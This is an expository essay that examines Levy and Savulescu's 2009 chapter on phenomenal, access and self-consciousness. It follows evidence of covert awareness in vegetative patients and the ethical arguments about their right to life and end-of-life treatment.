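# Levy and Savulescu on the Moral Significance of Phenomenal Consciousness

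## The brain scan behind the paper and the kinds of consciousness it separates

*Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness* (2009) is a ten-page chapter by the philosophers Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu, both then at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics, in a volume on coma science in the series *Progress in Brain Research*. Levy and Savulescu ask what would follow ethically if some patients diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state turned out to be conscious. Families and courts were deciding whether to withdraw life support or tube feeding from such patients, and the case of Terri Schiavo in the United States had made those decisions bitterly controversial. Opponents of withdrawal often pointed to patients' spontaneous movements as signs of consciousness, while supporters replied that the diagnosis ruled it out. In 2006, a team led by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen reported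 a brain scan that seemed to show that a patient diagnosed as vegetative was conscious. Levy and Savulescu largely accepted the finding but thought people were drawing too much from it, because different kinds of consciousness matter morally in different ways.

### What "conscious" can mean

A vegetative patient has come out of a coma and goes through cycles of sleep and waking, but shows no sign of awareness of herself or her surroundings. Doctors call the state persistent once it has lasted a month, and many now prefer the name "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". A patient in a minimally conscious state shows slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Her eyes may follow a moving object, or she may obey a command in the morning but not in the afternoon. The two states are hard to tell apart at the bedside. According to *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025), a survey of expert opinion,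 misdiagnosis can reach nearly 40 percent when doctors lack sensitive tests.

Clinicians who sort patients in this way generally define consciousness as "wakefulness with awareness", and they define awareness by behaviour. Any response beyond a reflex counts, even a gaze that rests on something for longer than chance would explain. Levy and Savulescu accept this as a stipulation, but they worry that everyone, including clinicians, then understands the word in its richer everyday sense. Some researchers had recommended painkillers for vegetative patients based on such evidence, a recommendation that makes sense only if awareness in the clinical sense comes with feeling.

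Levy and Savulescu separate the senses of consciousness using a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Information is access conscious if it is available at the same time to the systems that reason, plan, decide and control action, a definition that doesn't mention feeling.

Many neuroscientists work with an account of consciousness that is close to Block's access consciousness. On the global workspace model, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, the mind contains many specialised processes with few direct links to one another. One process's information reaches the others only through a shared workspace. This sharing allows flexible responses, which a startle reflex does not. Someone who consciously hears a fire alarm can leave, telephone for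 help, or remember that it is Tuesday, when the alarm is always tested.

Feeling and access normally occur together, so evidence of one is usually decent evidence of the other, but each might occur alone. Block has argued that people sometimes experience more than they can use. A person glancing round a crowded room may seem to see all of it in detail, while only a few of the details are available for report or decision. Access without feeling is at least conceivable too. Someone carrying out a thoroughly practised routine may be using information without any accompanying experience. Levy and Savulescu do not insist that this happens, and they leave open that access, once rich enough, automatically brings feeling with it, though nobody had shown that it does.

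Self-consciousness is a further ability, which Joshua Shepherd and Levy describe in *Consciousness and Morality* as roughly the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, and of one's features as one's own. Levy and Savulescu also have in mind the idea of oneself as lasting through time. A creature might feel pain, and act on it cleverly, without any such idea of itself.

### One patient, tennis and a house

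Owen's team tested one patient, a young woman diagnosed as vegetative. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking from room to room in her house, while functional MRI (fMRI) tracked her brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each period of imagining lasted 30 seconds. During the tennis periods, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in imagining coordinated movement. During the house periods, it rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, which is often active when people find their way around real or imagined places, and in the posterior parietal and lateral premotor cortex. Twelve healthy volunteers did the same tasks, and the team found no statistical difference between their activity and hers.

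Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain events sufficient for a conscious experience, but disagreed about what those events were. Owen's design avoids this disagreement. People judge one another to be conscious from conversation and sensible behaviour in new situations, without inspecting one another's brains. If a scanner can detect a mental performance of comparable difficulty, it gives the same sort of reason to think someone is conscious. Levy and Savulescu call this reasoning "unassailable" and say that any doubts must concern the choice of task. A suitable task must begin under voluntary control and leave an unambiguous trace in the brain.

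This is why they give so little weight to another of Owen's results, that the patient's brain processed ambiguous words appropriately. A brain can process the meaning of words unconsciously, but following an instruction to imagine something for half a minute seems to demand much more. There were also already signs that vegetative patients could process the meaning of words. Levy and Savulescu cite a 2004 study by Schoenle and Witzke, who recorded brain waves while patients heard sentences with fitting or ill-fitting last words. Healthy people produce a characteristic wave at an ill-fitting word. So did 12 percent of the vegetative patients and 77 percent of a group the researchers described as near-vegetative.

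### Could it have happened without consciousness?

Levy and Savulescu still question whether the patient's performance shows consciousness. They describe what they call zombie systems, processes that guide behaviour without consciousness, such as the visual routines that work out the path of an approaching object and make a person duck. (These are different from the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions as a human does but feels nothing.) Some social psychologists think such systems produce the great majority of ordinary actions. On that view, consciousness is a scarce resource reserved for complex or novel tasks, and automatic systems might have produced the patient's performance too.

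Greenberg, and separately Nachev and Husain, had put a narrower version of this objection to Owen. They suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the brain activity by priming, in which an unconsciously registered stimulus shapes a later response. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, answered that automatic responses to words last a few seconds, whereas the patient's lasted the full 30 and ended only when she heard the cue to rest. Automatic responses also occur in areas that process words, but hers occurred in areas that serve the two kinds of imagery. Finally, they ran the test Greenberg had suggested, though on only one healthy volunteer. They played the volunteer sentences such as "The man played tennis", with no instruction to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in any of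 these regions.

Levy and Savulescu do not consider the point about duration decisive. They cite experiments by the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues, who exposed people to stimuli associated with high performance and then gave them a word-finding task. When told to stop after two minutes, these primed participants were more likely than others to keep going. In a variation, the experimenters interrupted people after one minute, made them wait for five, and then let them choose between the word task and a more enjoyable one, rating cartoons. The primed participants again returned to the word task more often. Their goal had apparently persisted through the five-minute wait, although they had never consciously adopted it.

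So persistence alone does not prove consciousness. But unconscious priming is a weak rival explanation of the scan. Levy and Savulescu concede that Bargh's participants were fully conscious people with one unconsciously primed attitude. Those participants also kept going when told to stop, whereas Owen's patient stopped when told to rest. A lingering goal does not readily explain activity that begins and ends on cue and moves to a different part of the brain when the instruction changes. It also does not address Owen's argument from the location of the activity.

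Their other example is Ken Parks, who in 1987 drove 23 kilometres through the Ontario suburbs to the home of his parents-in-law and stabbed them both. A court accepted that he had acted in a state of automatism, in which people carry out complex, goal-directed behaviour apparently without consciousness. Levy and Savulescu suggest that he followed instructions in an extended sense because he kept to the layout of the streets, although they do not know whether he obeyed the traffic lights. They also admit that there is little direct evidence that people in automatism lack consciousness. Their claim relies on a theory that consciousness requires activity in the higher association areas of the cortex, which is absent in automatism. Driving is also a highly practised skill, whereas hardly anyone has practised imagining tennis for 30 seconds on request.

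Having raised all this, Levy and Savulescu come down on Owen's side. Priming cannot be ruled out, they write, but on balance the evidence can be taken to favour the view that the patient was conscious, and her instruction following is evidence of some degree of access consciousness. (Their introduction is bolder. There the results "leave little room for doubt" that some correctly diagnosed vegetative patients are conscious to some degree.)

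### Later scans and recordings

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others used the same imagery tasks with 54 patients. *Consensus on covert awareness* counts two patients with a vegetative diagnosis and three in a minimally conscious state who succeeded. One patient also answered yes/no questions about his own life, using one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no". His answers are harder to explain as responses to a trigger word, because he had to understand each question, recall the fact, and choose the imagery that matched the answer. They were also a step towards the kind of communication that Levy and Savulescu thought any test for self-consciousness would need.

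Researchers now call the condition cognitive motor dissociation, meaning that the patient's brain activity shows her following commands but her behaviour does not. In the largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 353 adults from six centres, using fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records brain waves through the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who obeyed no command at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) did so on a scan or recording. Only 43 (38 percent) of the 112 who obeyed commands at the bedside also did so on a scan or recording. The tests evidently miss many people who can follow instructions, probably because they require minutes of sustained attention and some short-term memory as well as understanding the words.

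*Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article on suffering in these patients, gives one in four as an upper estimate for people diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. But Bodien's 241 patients also included minimally conscious patients who showed signs such as following an object with their eyes, and these made up 53 percent of the 60 who passed. The published percentages imply that about 28 of some 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state passed, or one in five. The rate also ranged from 2 percent at one centre to 45 percent at another, and the patients were a convenience sample, so no single figure is a very reliable estimate for hospitals in general.

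The newest work tries to let unresponsive patients control a sound with their brain activity. In October 2026 the neurologist Jan Claassen and his team at Columbia University published a study of 41 such patients, tested a few days after acute brain injury. The team had found signs of hidden consciousness in 15 percent of unresponsive patients in 2019. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), a news report from the university's medical center, explains that the patient hears a beeping tone through headphones and a recorded voice asks her to change its frequency by trying to open and close her hands. A computer reads her EEG as she tries and adjusts the tone in real time. After brief training, about one patient in three could control the tone, including every patient in whom a separate test had found cognitive motor dissociation.

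A month later, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) published a warning about EEG methods, *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They rebuilt ten published analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had not been given a command, so any positive result was false. Seven of the ten, including the one from Claassen's 2019 study, gave false positives for between 0 and 6.9 percent of patients. The other three gave them for 23.3, 22.2 and 13.8 percent, and had similar rates in 730 new patients. With one of those three, the share of patients with at least one false positive rose from 14 percent after a single run to 63 percent after seven.

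The 22.2 percent false positive rate came from a method that du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*. They asked 44 participants, including 14 with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and 17 who were minimally conscious, to imagine movements repeatedly. They used the rule to decide who should go on to further training, which requires less evidence than a finding of awareness. When Gorenshtein and colleagues added the check against chance that the original paper also reports, the rate fell to 2.3 percent. The 23.3 percent rate came from a 2011 method that compares the frequency spectra of brain waves, and a statistical correction brought it below 1 percent in new patients.

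Levy and Savulescu worried that a genuine response might be unconscious, whereas the problem here is that there may be no response at all. This problem doesn't apply to Owen's 2006 result, which came from an fMRI study. It is relevant to the six-centre figures, because 13 of the 60 positive patients had EEG only and some of the centres compared spectra. Gorenshtein and colleagues add that their results do not show that any patient in the original studies was a false positive.

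### The comparison with akinetic mutism

Levy, meanwhile, had become more sceptical than he was in 2009, prompted by Colin Klein's *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017). Klein's paper compares the responsive patients with people who have severe akinetic mutism, a rare disorder in which patients cannot form and maintain intentions to act. They do next to nothing when left alone, but they may follow instructions if prompted in the right way, and some can even read a text and answer questions about it.

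In *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a blog post on work with the philosopher Will Davies, Levy uses the comparison to argue against Owen. The inference from the scan is that following an instruction shows agency, which in turn shows consciousness. But the vegetative patients in question have damage in much the same parts of the brain as akinetic mutes, who follow instructions without, in Levy's view, being agents in the full sense. Agency requires some independence from the stimulus and some flexibility of response. Plants also respond to stimuli, but we don't call them agents. If the vegetative patients act only when an experimenter prompts them, there is room to doubt that they are conscious, especially between prompts.

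Klein does not go that far. He thinks the responsive patients are probably still conscious. His reasons, according to Levy, are that people with milder akinetic mutism describe a curiously empty kind of experience, and that some who recover remember what happened around them while they were ill. Levy answers that the descriptions may themselves be prompted responses, and that a patient may later recall information that was not conscious when the brain took it in. Both replies are possible, but they would also discredit nearly any testimony about consciousness, which is a lot to reject in order to keep doubting that these patients are conscious.

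The comparison with plants is strained, too. Akinetic mutes lack the ability to start an action. Once started, a person who answers questions about a text she has just read is combining language, memory and judgement in a way no fixed routine could. By the standard of the 2009 chapter, such flexible use of information is the mark of access consciousness. It is also doubtful that the comparison extends far beyond Owen's first patients. Claassen's team has evidence that in cognitive motor dissociation, communication breaks down between the brain regions for higher cognition and those that control the muscles. On that account, the patients are trying to move and failing, which is a different problem from the akinetic mute's inability to start.

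A reader of the post, from the research group at Western University in Canada where Owen works, pointed out that the standard bedside scales also treat responses to commands as signs of consciousness, so if the argument defeats the scan, it seems to defeat them as well. Levy partly agreed. He still counted flexible, intelligent action as a marker of consciousness, but said that the inconsistent and undemanding responses behind many minimally conscious diagnoses may be overlearned habits. That may be true of following a moving object with the eyes. It is harder to believe of the imagery tasks, since most of the patients in Bodien's study who could obey a command at the bedside failed them.

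## The argument from kinds of consciousness to a right to life

Levy and Savulescu think that if Owen's patient was conscious, her consciousness would mainly change how doctors should treat her while she lives. A common reaction to the scan was that doctors should keep her alive if she was conscious. Levy and Savulescu's argument has five premises.

1. A being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences is a moral patient, which means that others must take its welfare into account for its own sake.
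2. Feeling alone gives a being a claim about how its experiences go, but no interest in continuing to live.
3. A being has a right to life only if its life matters to it. For that, it must be able to think of itself as lasting through time, remember its past, make plans, and have preferences about how its life goes.
4. These abilities depend on a sustained and self-referring kind of access consciousness.
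5. The brain scans do not show that vegetative patients have this kind of access consciousness.

A being that meets the condition in premise 3 is a person in the philosophers' sense, with the full moral status of an ordinary adult human. An ape could be a person in this sense, and a human with severe brain damage might not be.

Premises 3 to 5 imply that nobody can yet say these patients have a right to life. Levy and Savulescu want the stronger conclusion that there is little reason to keep them alive. But people often have good reason to help others who have no right to that help, so a patient without a right to life might still benefit from living. Only premise 2, the premise most open to doubt, rules this out.

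The right itself is a limited one. Some philosophers defend an inviolability that gives way only to what Robert Nozick called a "major moral catastrophe". In Levy and Savulescu's sense, enough comparable goods can override the right to life, but no number of trivial ones can. So saving many lives might justify killing one person, while curing any number of mild headaches could not. (The examples are not theirs, and they do not say how many comparable goods would be enough.)

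Levy and Savulescu cite Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan for the condition in premise 3. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer contrasts self-conscious beings, who lead lives of their own, with merely conscious ones, which he compares to receptacles for pleasure and pain. He thinks that killing a person normally frustrates many preferences about the future, whereas a fish's struggle on a hook shows only that it wants the pain or fear to stop. Shepherd (2017) discusses *Practical Ethics* at length in *The Moral Insignificance of Self‐consciousness*. Michael Tooley had already defended a similar condition in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), where he argued that a right to life depends on being able to want to go on existing as a subject of experiences, and that nobody can want this without a concept of oneself as such a subject.

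Levy and Savulescu add the link to kinds of consciousness. To want something for next year, a being has to bring information together for reasoning and deliberation, which feeling alone does not do. Some kinds of access are not enough either, since many animals probably have information in a global workspace without being able to plan a life. The workspace must also carry information about the being itself and keep it available long enough to link mental states across time. Someone who hopes that next year will be better than this one has to hold the two years in mind together and think of both as hers. Levy and Savulescu call this lasting availability "diachronic access consciousness" and suggest that self-consciousness may be impossible without it.

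### Animals and the mirror test

Levy and Savulescu think most nonhuman animals can feel but have no right to life. They accept that causing an animal pain therefore needs a good justification, while even a trivial human interest can justify killing it painlessly if nothing else is at stake. Great apes and perhaps cetaceans (whales and dolphins) are possible exceptions, because they pass tests, such as recognising themselves in a mirror, that are supposed to require a conception of oneself as a separate being.

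Mirror self-recognition is weak evidence for what premise 3 requires. An ape that uses a mirror to inspect its face connects the image with its body as it is now, but it need not remember last year or care about next year. An animal that relies on smell might have some sense of itself and still ignore the mirror. Shepherd points out that Singer suggests many fish and birds may be self-conscious, so the list of exceptions could extend well beyond apes and whales.

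### One patient, from scan to treatment

If the young woman who imagined playing tennis can feel, her pain matters morally, and doctors have reason to give her painkillers and perhaps sedatives and antidepressants. But her capacity to feel gives them no reason to continue tube feeding. According to the introduction to the 2009 chapter, they would have that reason only if her mental states were at least as sophisticated as a child's, and as connected across time.

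The scan showed that she could understand an instruction and follow it for 30 seconds. She also had to remember the rooms of her house to imagine them, so she had some access to her own past. Neither ability shows whether she cared what would happen to her a month later. On this evidence, Levy and Savulescu see little reason to keep such a patient alive, and perhaps even some reason to end her life.

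But if the scan predicted that she would become a person again, doctors would have good reason to keep her alive until she did. Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009) report in *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients* that she and another patient who had responded to such instructions later improved enough to meet the criteria for a minimally conscious state. Levy and Savulescu would not count this as enough, because in their view a minimally conscious patient is not a person and does not benefit from being in that state unless she is on the way to something better.

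### Painless killing, infants and dementia

A being that can only feel may still have an interest in continuing to live. A cow with years of comfortable grazing ahead of it seems to lose something if a farmer kills it in its sleep. If each pleasant afternoon is good for the cow, it is hard to see why losing all the later ones is not bad for it. Levy and Savulescu support premise 2 by appealing to the widespread view that killing animals painlessly needs little justification. Most people who hold that view also eat meat, which makes them poor judges of it.

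Singer offers more of an argument, holding that merely conscious animals are replaceable. If someone kills them while they are unconscious and creates the same number of others in their place, then from the animals' own perspective this is no different from losing consciousness and regaining it. But this does not establish premise 2. Without replacement, the world contains less happiness than it would have done, which is at least some reason not to kill, and when doctors withdraw a patient's feeding tube, nobody creates a new patient as a replacement.

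McMahan's view differs from Levy and Savulescu's more than their citation suggests. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he measures a being's interest in living partly by how much good its future holds and partly by how closely its present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy that good. Animals and newborns have few such connections, so their interest in living is weak, but they still have one. This view seems more plausible than premise 2, and it would change the clinical conclusion. A patient with pleasant experiences ahead of her would have some interest in living to have them, which doctors would need to weigh against her suffering and the needs of others.

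Newborn babies are a harder test for premise 3. They can feel, but they have no plans or preferences about how their lives go, so they seem to lack a right to life. Tooley accepts this conclusion, and adds that adult cats, dogs and polar bears may have the right that babies lack. McMahan includes newborns among the beings whose nature arguably gives them a lower moral status than ours. Levy and Savulescu's remarks about prognosis suggest a gentler reply. If good prospects of becoming a person again are a reason to keep a patient alive, a healthy baby's prospects are better than any patient's. But the patient would be regaining personhood, whereas the baby has never been a person. If prospects alone are enough, they would seem to protect embryos too.

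Premise 3 also implies that a woman with advanced dementia who enjoys music and her meals but has no concept of next week no longer has a right to life. Levy and Savulescu do offer their own reply here, that having once been a person may entitle someone to a kind of respect that animals are not owed. But their example is burial, and that kind of respect is compatible with letting her die.

Her earlier wishes matter more. Wilkinson and colleagues, including Savulescu, say that an advance directive may guide a decision to continue treatment as well as one to stop it. If she wrote, while she was well, that she wanted to live for as long as she enjoyed her food, she was stating a preference about how her life should go. That preference does not obviously stop counting once she has forgotten it.

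### Shepherd's doubts about self-consciousness

Shepherd thinks philosophers credit self-consciousness with what other abilities do. One of his examples is the western scrub jay, a bird that hides food. It prefers worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Four hours after hiding both, the birds usually look for the worms first, and after 124 hours they usually look for the peanuts. In another experiment, jays learned that they would get breakfast in one compartment but not in another. When given food to hide, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. Shepherd leaves open whether jays are self-conscious, but this behaviour doesn't require it. A jay could do all this with beliefs about food, places and times, and a desire for food later on, without thinking of the later hunger as its own.

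So an animal may want things for tomorrow without having any idea of itself. Clive Wearing, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described, is close to the reverse case. A brain infection left him with a memory span of a few seconds. In his journal he kept writing that he was now properly awake for the first time, and crossing out the previous entry. He was plainly thinking about himself, which counts against the suggestion that self-consciousness needs diachronic access, unless access over a few seconds is enough.

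Shepherd then asks us to imagine two creatures with simple minds and no feelings, alike except that one can think of its fleeting perceptions as its own. He doubts that this ability gives anyone a strong reason not to kill the creature that has it. He says the same of two sophisticated creatures that have feelings and differ only in this ability. Someone might value self-consciousness for its own sake, as they might value being able to form mental images, but neither ability seems to be what makes killing wrong.

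Levy and Savulescu can agree about the simple pair, because they value self-consciousness for what it makes possible. They would disagree about the sophisticated pair. With a good memory and imagination, only the creature that can think of itself could form preferences about how its own life goes. But they still have to explain why such preferences give a creature a right to life when a desire for tomorrow's breakfast, which death also frustrates, does not. Perhaps the reason is that a person's plans connect so many desires over so many years. That looks like a difference of degree, which would support Shepherd's suggestion that we should ask about cognitive sophistication as a whole.

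### Respect without personhood

Diane O'Leary, in *The Value of Consciousness in Medicine* (2021), accepts that access consciousness is more central to personhood than feeling. (She describes access consciousness as including self-consciousness over time, which Block's definition does not.) But she denies that a patient has to be a person to command full respect. She argues that a conscious patient has authority over her own body because her experience of it is private and inescapable, and that doctors must respect this authority even if she cannot use it to make decisions. She also points out that nobody thinks a suffering patient has a weaker claim to pain relief because her reasoning is poor.

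Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, replies that access-conscious states are just as private. If he is thinking about giraffes, nobody else can know unless he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything. He sees no way to deny that such thoughts are private without denying the same of feelings. Scanners may one day read people's thoughts, but he sees no reason they could not detect feelings too. Levy also objects that mice are almost certainly conscious. If being conscious entitles them to a kind of respect that forbids trading their welfare for that of others, nobody may set traps to protect a grain store, however many people depend on the grain.

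Levy is right that privacy does not set feeling apart. He is less convincing about our inability to escape our bodies, which is terrible when the body hurts. Levy himself says that pain is bad in large part because of how it seems. But this brings O'Leary's argument close to premise 1, which already requires doctors to relieve pain. It is also unclear what respecting a patient's authority over her body would require when the decision is whether to keep feeding her and she cannot say what she wants.

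### The case for caution

Hohwy and Reutens (2009), in *A Case for Increased Caution in End of Life Decisions*, dispute similar arguments that Levy made elsewhere. They argue that ending the life of an unconscious being is easier to justify than ending the life of a conscious one. The scans make it more likely that some vegetative patients are conscious, so ending these patients' lives has become harder to justify. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to establish which kind of consciousness matters for a right to life, and then that the patient's brain cannot support it. In 2009 nobody was close to doing either. For instance, a network of brain regions that is active when people think about themselves behaved fairly normally at rest in patients with disorders of consciousness.

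They also offer a counterexample to premise 3. Surgeons removed large parts of the medial temporal lobes of a patient known as HM to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He lived in a moving window of a couple of minutes and could not follow a long-term plan, because he would forget having made it. They write that it would be "ludicrous" to deny him a right to life, and suspect that we react this way partly because he had such a rich conscious life. They then ask us to imagine vegetative patients as like HM but with a narrower window, and doubt that the window's width could decide who has a right to life.

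Levy and Savulescu could answer that HM remembered his life before the operation and could still care how his life went. These abilities explain his right to life at least as well as the richness of his experience does, since many animals may have rich experiences too. But this answer weakens their requirement, because if a couple of minutes of sustained access is enough for HM, the patient who imagined tennis for 30 seconds may not fall far short of meeting it.

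The deeper disagreement is about how to treat a patient when nobody knows whether she has the abilities in premise 3. Levy and Savulescu want good reason to think she has them before granting her a right to life. Hohwy and Reutens think even a small chance that she is like a conscious but completely paralysed person calls for caution. Hohwy and Reutens have the better rule for deciding about a right to life, because a person wrongly denied that right could lose her life.

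But keeping a patient alive can also be a serious mistake. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study in which minimally conscious patients appeared to feel pain, and they compare being fully aware but unable to communicate to the worst kind of solitary confinement. They conclude that finding consciousness may give doctors more reason to let a patient die. Hohwy and Reutens are less sure that such a life must be wretched, and suggest that it might be like lying half asleep in a warm bed on a Sunday morning.

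There is less to dispute about the manner of death. Doctors usually end these patients' lives by withdrawing treatment such as tube feeding, and a patient who can feel may suffer from thirst as well as pain. Painkillers may not relieve thirst, so Hohwy and Reutens say that deep sedation may be necessary. Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues (2007) raised the possibility of swifter methods in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*. Hohwy and Reutens are more hesitant about these methods, which would challenge existing law.

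### Asking the patient

Levy and Savulescu end by calling for a test that could show that premise 5 no longer holds. The test would look for desires about how the patient's life goes, and for hopes or fears about the future, and they see no way to do this without communicating with her. They say that success would put a patient's moral status "beyond any doubt", but failure would show very little, because a conscious patient might be unable to communicate for many reasons.

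The yes/no scanning studies let patients communicate, but so far only a few have been able to. At a conference in June 2009, Hohwy and Reutens heard laboratories report that about 10 percent of the patients tested could communicate this way. In the study that Monti and Owen published the next year, one patient answered questions this way. To do so, he needed information about himself and had to hold it in mind for a while, which partly meets what Levy and Savulescu asked for.

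But the questions were about facts, and a person can know the facts of his past without caring about his future. To find out whether he cares, researchers would have to ask him what he wants, on different days and in different words. A single "yes" might be a slip or the result of a bad morning, while consistent answers would be evidence of a lasting preference. Yes/no questions would also reveal only the hopes that somebody thought to ask about. Even consistent answers might not satisfy Levy now, given his doubts in *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state* about patients who act only when prompted, but a person can have a preference and reveal it only when asked.

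The most useful question to ask the patient may be whether she wants treatment to continue. Wilkinson and colleagues mention this as a possible use of scanning. A reliable answer would be strong evidence that she has a right to life, even if she wanted treatment to stop, because it would reveal a preference about how her own life goes.

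## Whether feeling is needed for moral status, or enough for it

The 2009 chapter leaves it unclear whether a being that feels nothing could have a right to life. On page 367, Levy and Savulescu write that the abilities behind full moral status "require access consciousness, not phenomenal consciousness". Taken literally, this means that a philosophical zombie, who remembers and plans as we do but feels nothing, could be a person. But on page 368 they include feeling among the requirements for the same abilities, writing that the holder of a right to life must be "capable not merely of phenomenal and access consciousness, but also of self-consciousness".

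Levy and Savulescu wanted to explain why ordinary adults have a right that cows lack, and they probably weren't thinking about zombies. Since cows can feel too, feeling can't be the difference, but that doesn't settle whether a person must also be able to feel. They also thought that sufficiently rich access consciousness might bring feeling with it, in which case the question would never arise for a real being.

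Levy later settled on the first reading. In his handbook chapter with Shepherd, he cites the 2009 chapter for the view that a serious interest in living depends on access consciousness and not on feeling. He adds that most of what we care about is a matter of information, and that even the satisfaction of getting what we wanted might consist in registering that we have got it. Shepherd was not persuaded, and the two describe themselves as "of two minds".

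### Savulescu's other paper of 2009

In the same year, Savulescu and the philosopher Guy Kahane gave feeling a much larger role in *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness* (Kahane and Savulescu 2009). They take phenomenal consciousness to be the kind of consciousness that matters morally. They also argue that a patient's being conscious may strengthen the reasons to let her die, and that these reasons may be stronger still if she retains significant cognitive function.

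Savulescu's papers with Levy and with Kahane both argue that finding consciousness in a patient does not automatically give doctors a reason to keep her alive, but they differ on how her cognitive abilities matter. According to the paper with Levy, the more she can remember and plan, the closer she comes to having a right to life. According to the paper with Kahane, the same abilities may count in favour of letting her die, presumably because a patient who understands that she is trapped suffers more.

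Both could be true, since someone can have a right to life and also a life that is bad for her. It is harder to reconcile what the papers imply about a patient who has access consciousness but no feeling. If phenomenal consciousness is the kind that matters, her ability to think and plan gives doctors little reason to protect her. But according to Levy and Savulescu's chapter (p. 367), that ability could make her a person.

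### Levy's case for function

Levy (2014), in *The value of consciousness*, argues that functional and representational properties explain much of what matters to us and about us. A functional property concerns what a mental state does, such as what causes it and how it affects behaviour. According to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), Levy argues that a zombie could value some things and dislike others, and that events could further or frustrate its interests. Its life could also go well on at least two of the three main theories of well-being. On one, a good life is one in which you get what you want, and the concept of wanting does not include feeling. On another, a good life contains things like friendship, education and health, which a zombie could also have.

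The third theory, hedonism, measures a life by its pleasure and pain, which seems to rule zombies out. Levy answers with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's research on "flow", complete absorption in a challenging activity. People often report being happiest during flow, although they are barely aware of themselves or of what they are experiencing. Levy takes this to suggest that happiness may need little or no phenomenal consciousness. But as Philosophical Disquisitions objects, he may be confusing the loss of self-awareness with the loss of experience. A climber absorbed in a rock face has stopped thinking about herself, but she still sees the rock and feels it under her fingers.

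Ten years later, in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy turned to differences in status between species. His opponents might answer the example of mice and grain stores by saying that people have a higher status because human experience is richer. Levy doubts that anyone knows it is richer. Bats navigate by echolocation, platypuses sense electric fields, and a mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light receptor, compared with our three. An animal may also suffer more than a person from the same injury, because it cannot tell itself that the pain will soon be over.

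Ranking beings by the richness of their experience would mean ranking people too. Levy says that, apart from pain, his own experiences seem fainter than those other people describe, and he does not think this makes it less wrong to kill him. In an earlier book, Shepherd tried to avoid such rankings by arguing that comparisons would rarely be appropriate. A composer gets more out of a Debussy étude than a small child does, but the child's experience of play may be purer and more intense. Levy replies that a person who starts with richer experiences may develop richer ones in many areas of life. If we can't compare experiences, we also can't use their richness to justify favouring people over mice.

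The number of light receptors an animal has is a poor guide to how much it feels. Still, Levy is right that a person's moral status does not depend on how vivid her experience is. So feeling does not determine how much a being counts, but a being might still need some feeling to count at all. Perhaps any feeling is enough for a being to count, and how much it counts depends on its other abilities. Levy briefly considers this possibility, and the cases of mice and shrimps do not rule it out.

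To show that feeling is unnecessary for moral status, Levy has to argue that a being could have whatever makes feeling seem important without feeling anything. Kahane and Savulescu appeal to a conscious being's point of view. Levy answers that "point of view" is a functional notion, because the global workspace is enough to produce one.

Levy says the same about endorsing one's own words. The philosopher Charles Siewert holds that we make an unplanned remark our own only if we experience ourselves as endorsing it. Levy imagines a man named Donald whose feelings come and go while the rest of his mind works normally. Donald says something deeply racist, which is in character and which he stands by. Levy thinks it would be absurd to excuse him because his feelings were absent at the time.

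The example is convincing about responsibility, but Levy's claim about points of view is less secure. In one sense, a creature has a point of view if it gathers information from where it is and acts on that information. In another sense, it has one only if things can matter to it. Levy explains the first sense well, but his opponents deny that anything could matter to a creature without feeling, however well it handles information.

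### Losing all feeling

The strongest support for his opponents is a thought experiment that Siewert introduced in 1998. Uriah Kriegel gives a version in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*. God tells you that in 24 hours you will permanently become a zombie, functioning exactly as before but feeling nothing, but that you will live for 900 years, grow enormously rich and write a book that transforms philosophy. Kriegel expects that if you care only about your own well-being, you will be very disappointed. The devil then threatens to kill you a week or two after the change and put an identical zombie in your place. Kriegel thinks this threat won't bother you, because you will already have lost everything that made your life worth living for you.

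God could point out that you will keep your access consciousness, but Kriegel doubts that this would comfort you, because God would only be promising that you will be a complicated automaton. Anything with the right structure could have access consciousness, even a system of beer cans if it were organised well enough.

In an earlier paper, *The Value of Consciousness*, Kriegel uses a similar choice to answer a familiar objection. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you a perfect simulation of a wonderful life. Most people say they would refuse to enter it, which suggests that pleasant experience is not all they want. But Kriegel thinks it would be foolish to stay outside the machine if you could do so only by becoming a zombie. He also thinks most people would accept a life with considerably more pain than pleasure rather than lose all feeling. If so, we value being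 conscious for its own sake, as well as for the pleasure it allows.

Levy isn't sure he shares these reactions, and he suspects that they depend on when and where a person lives. The Greeks of Homer's time valued heroic glory above life, and poets as well as warriors could win it, so they might have accepted God's offer for their own sakes. But a warrior's choice to die for glory doesn't show that being dead is good for him. A Greek could likewise accept the offer and still agree with Kriegel that losing all feeling is as bad as dying. Levy concedes that this position is consistent, and concludes only that Kriegel's intuition cannot settle the matter without further argument.

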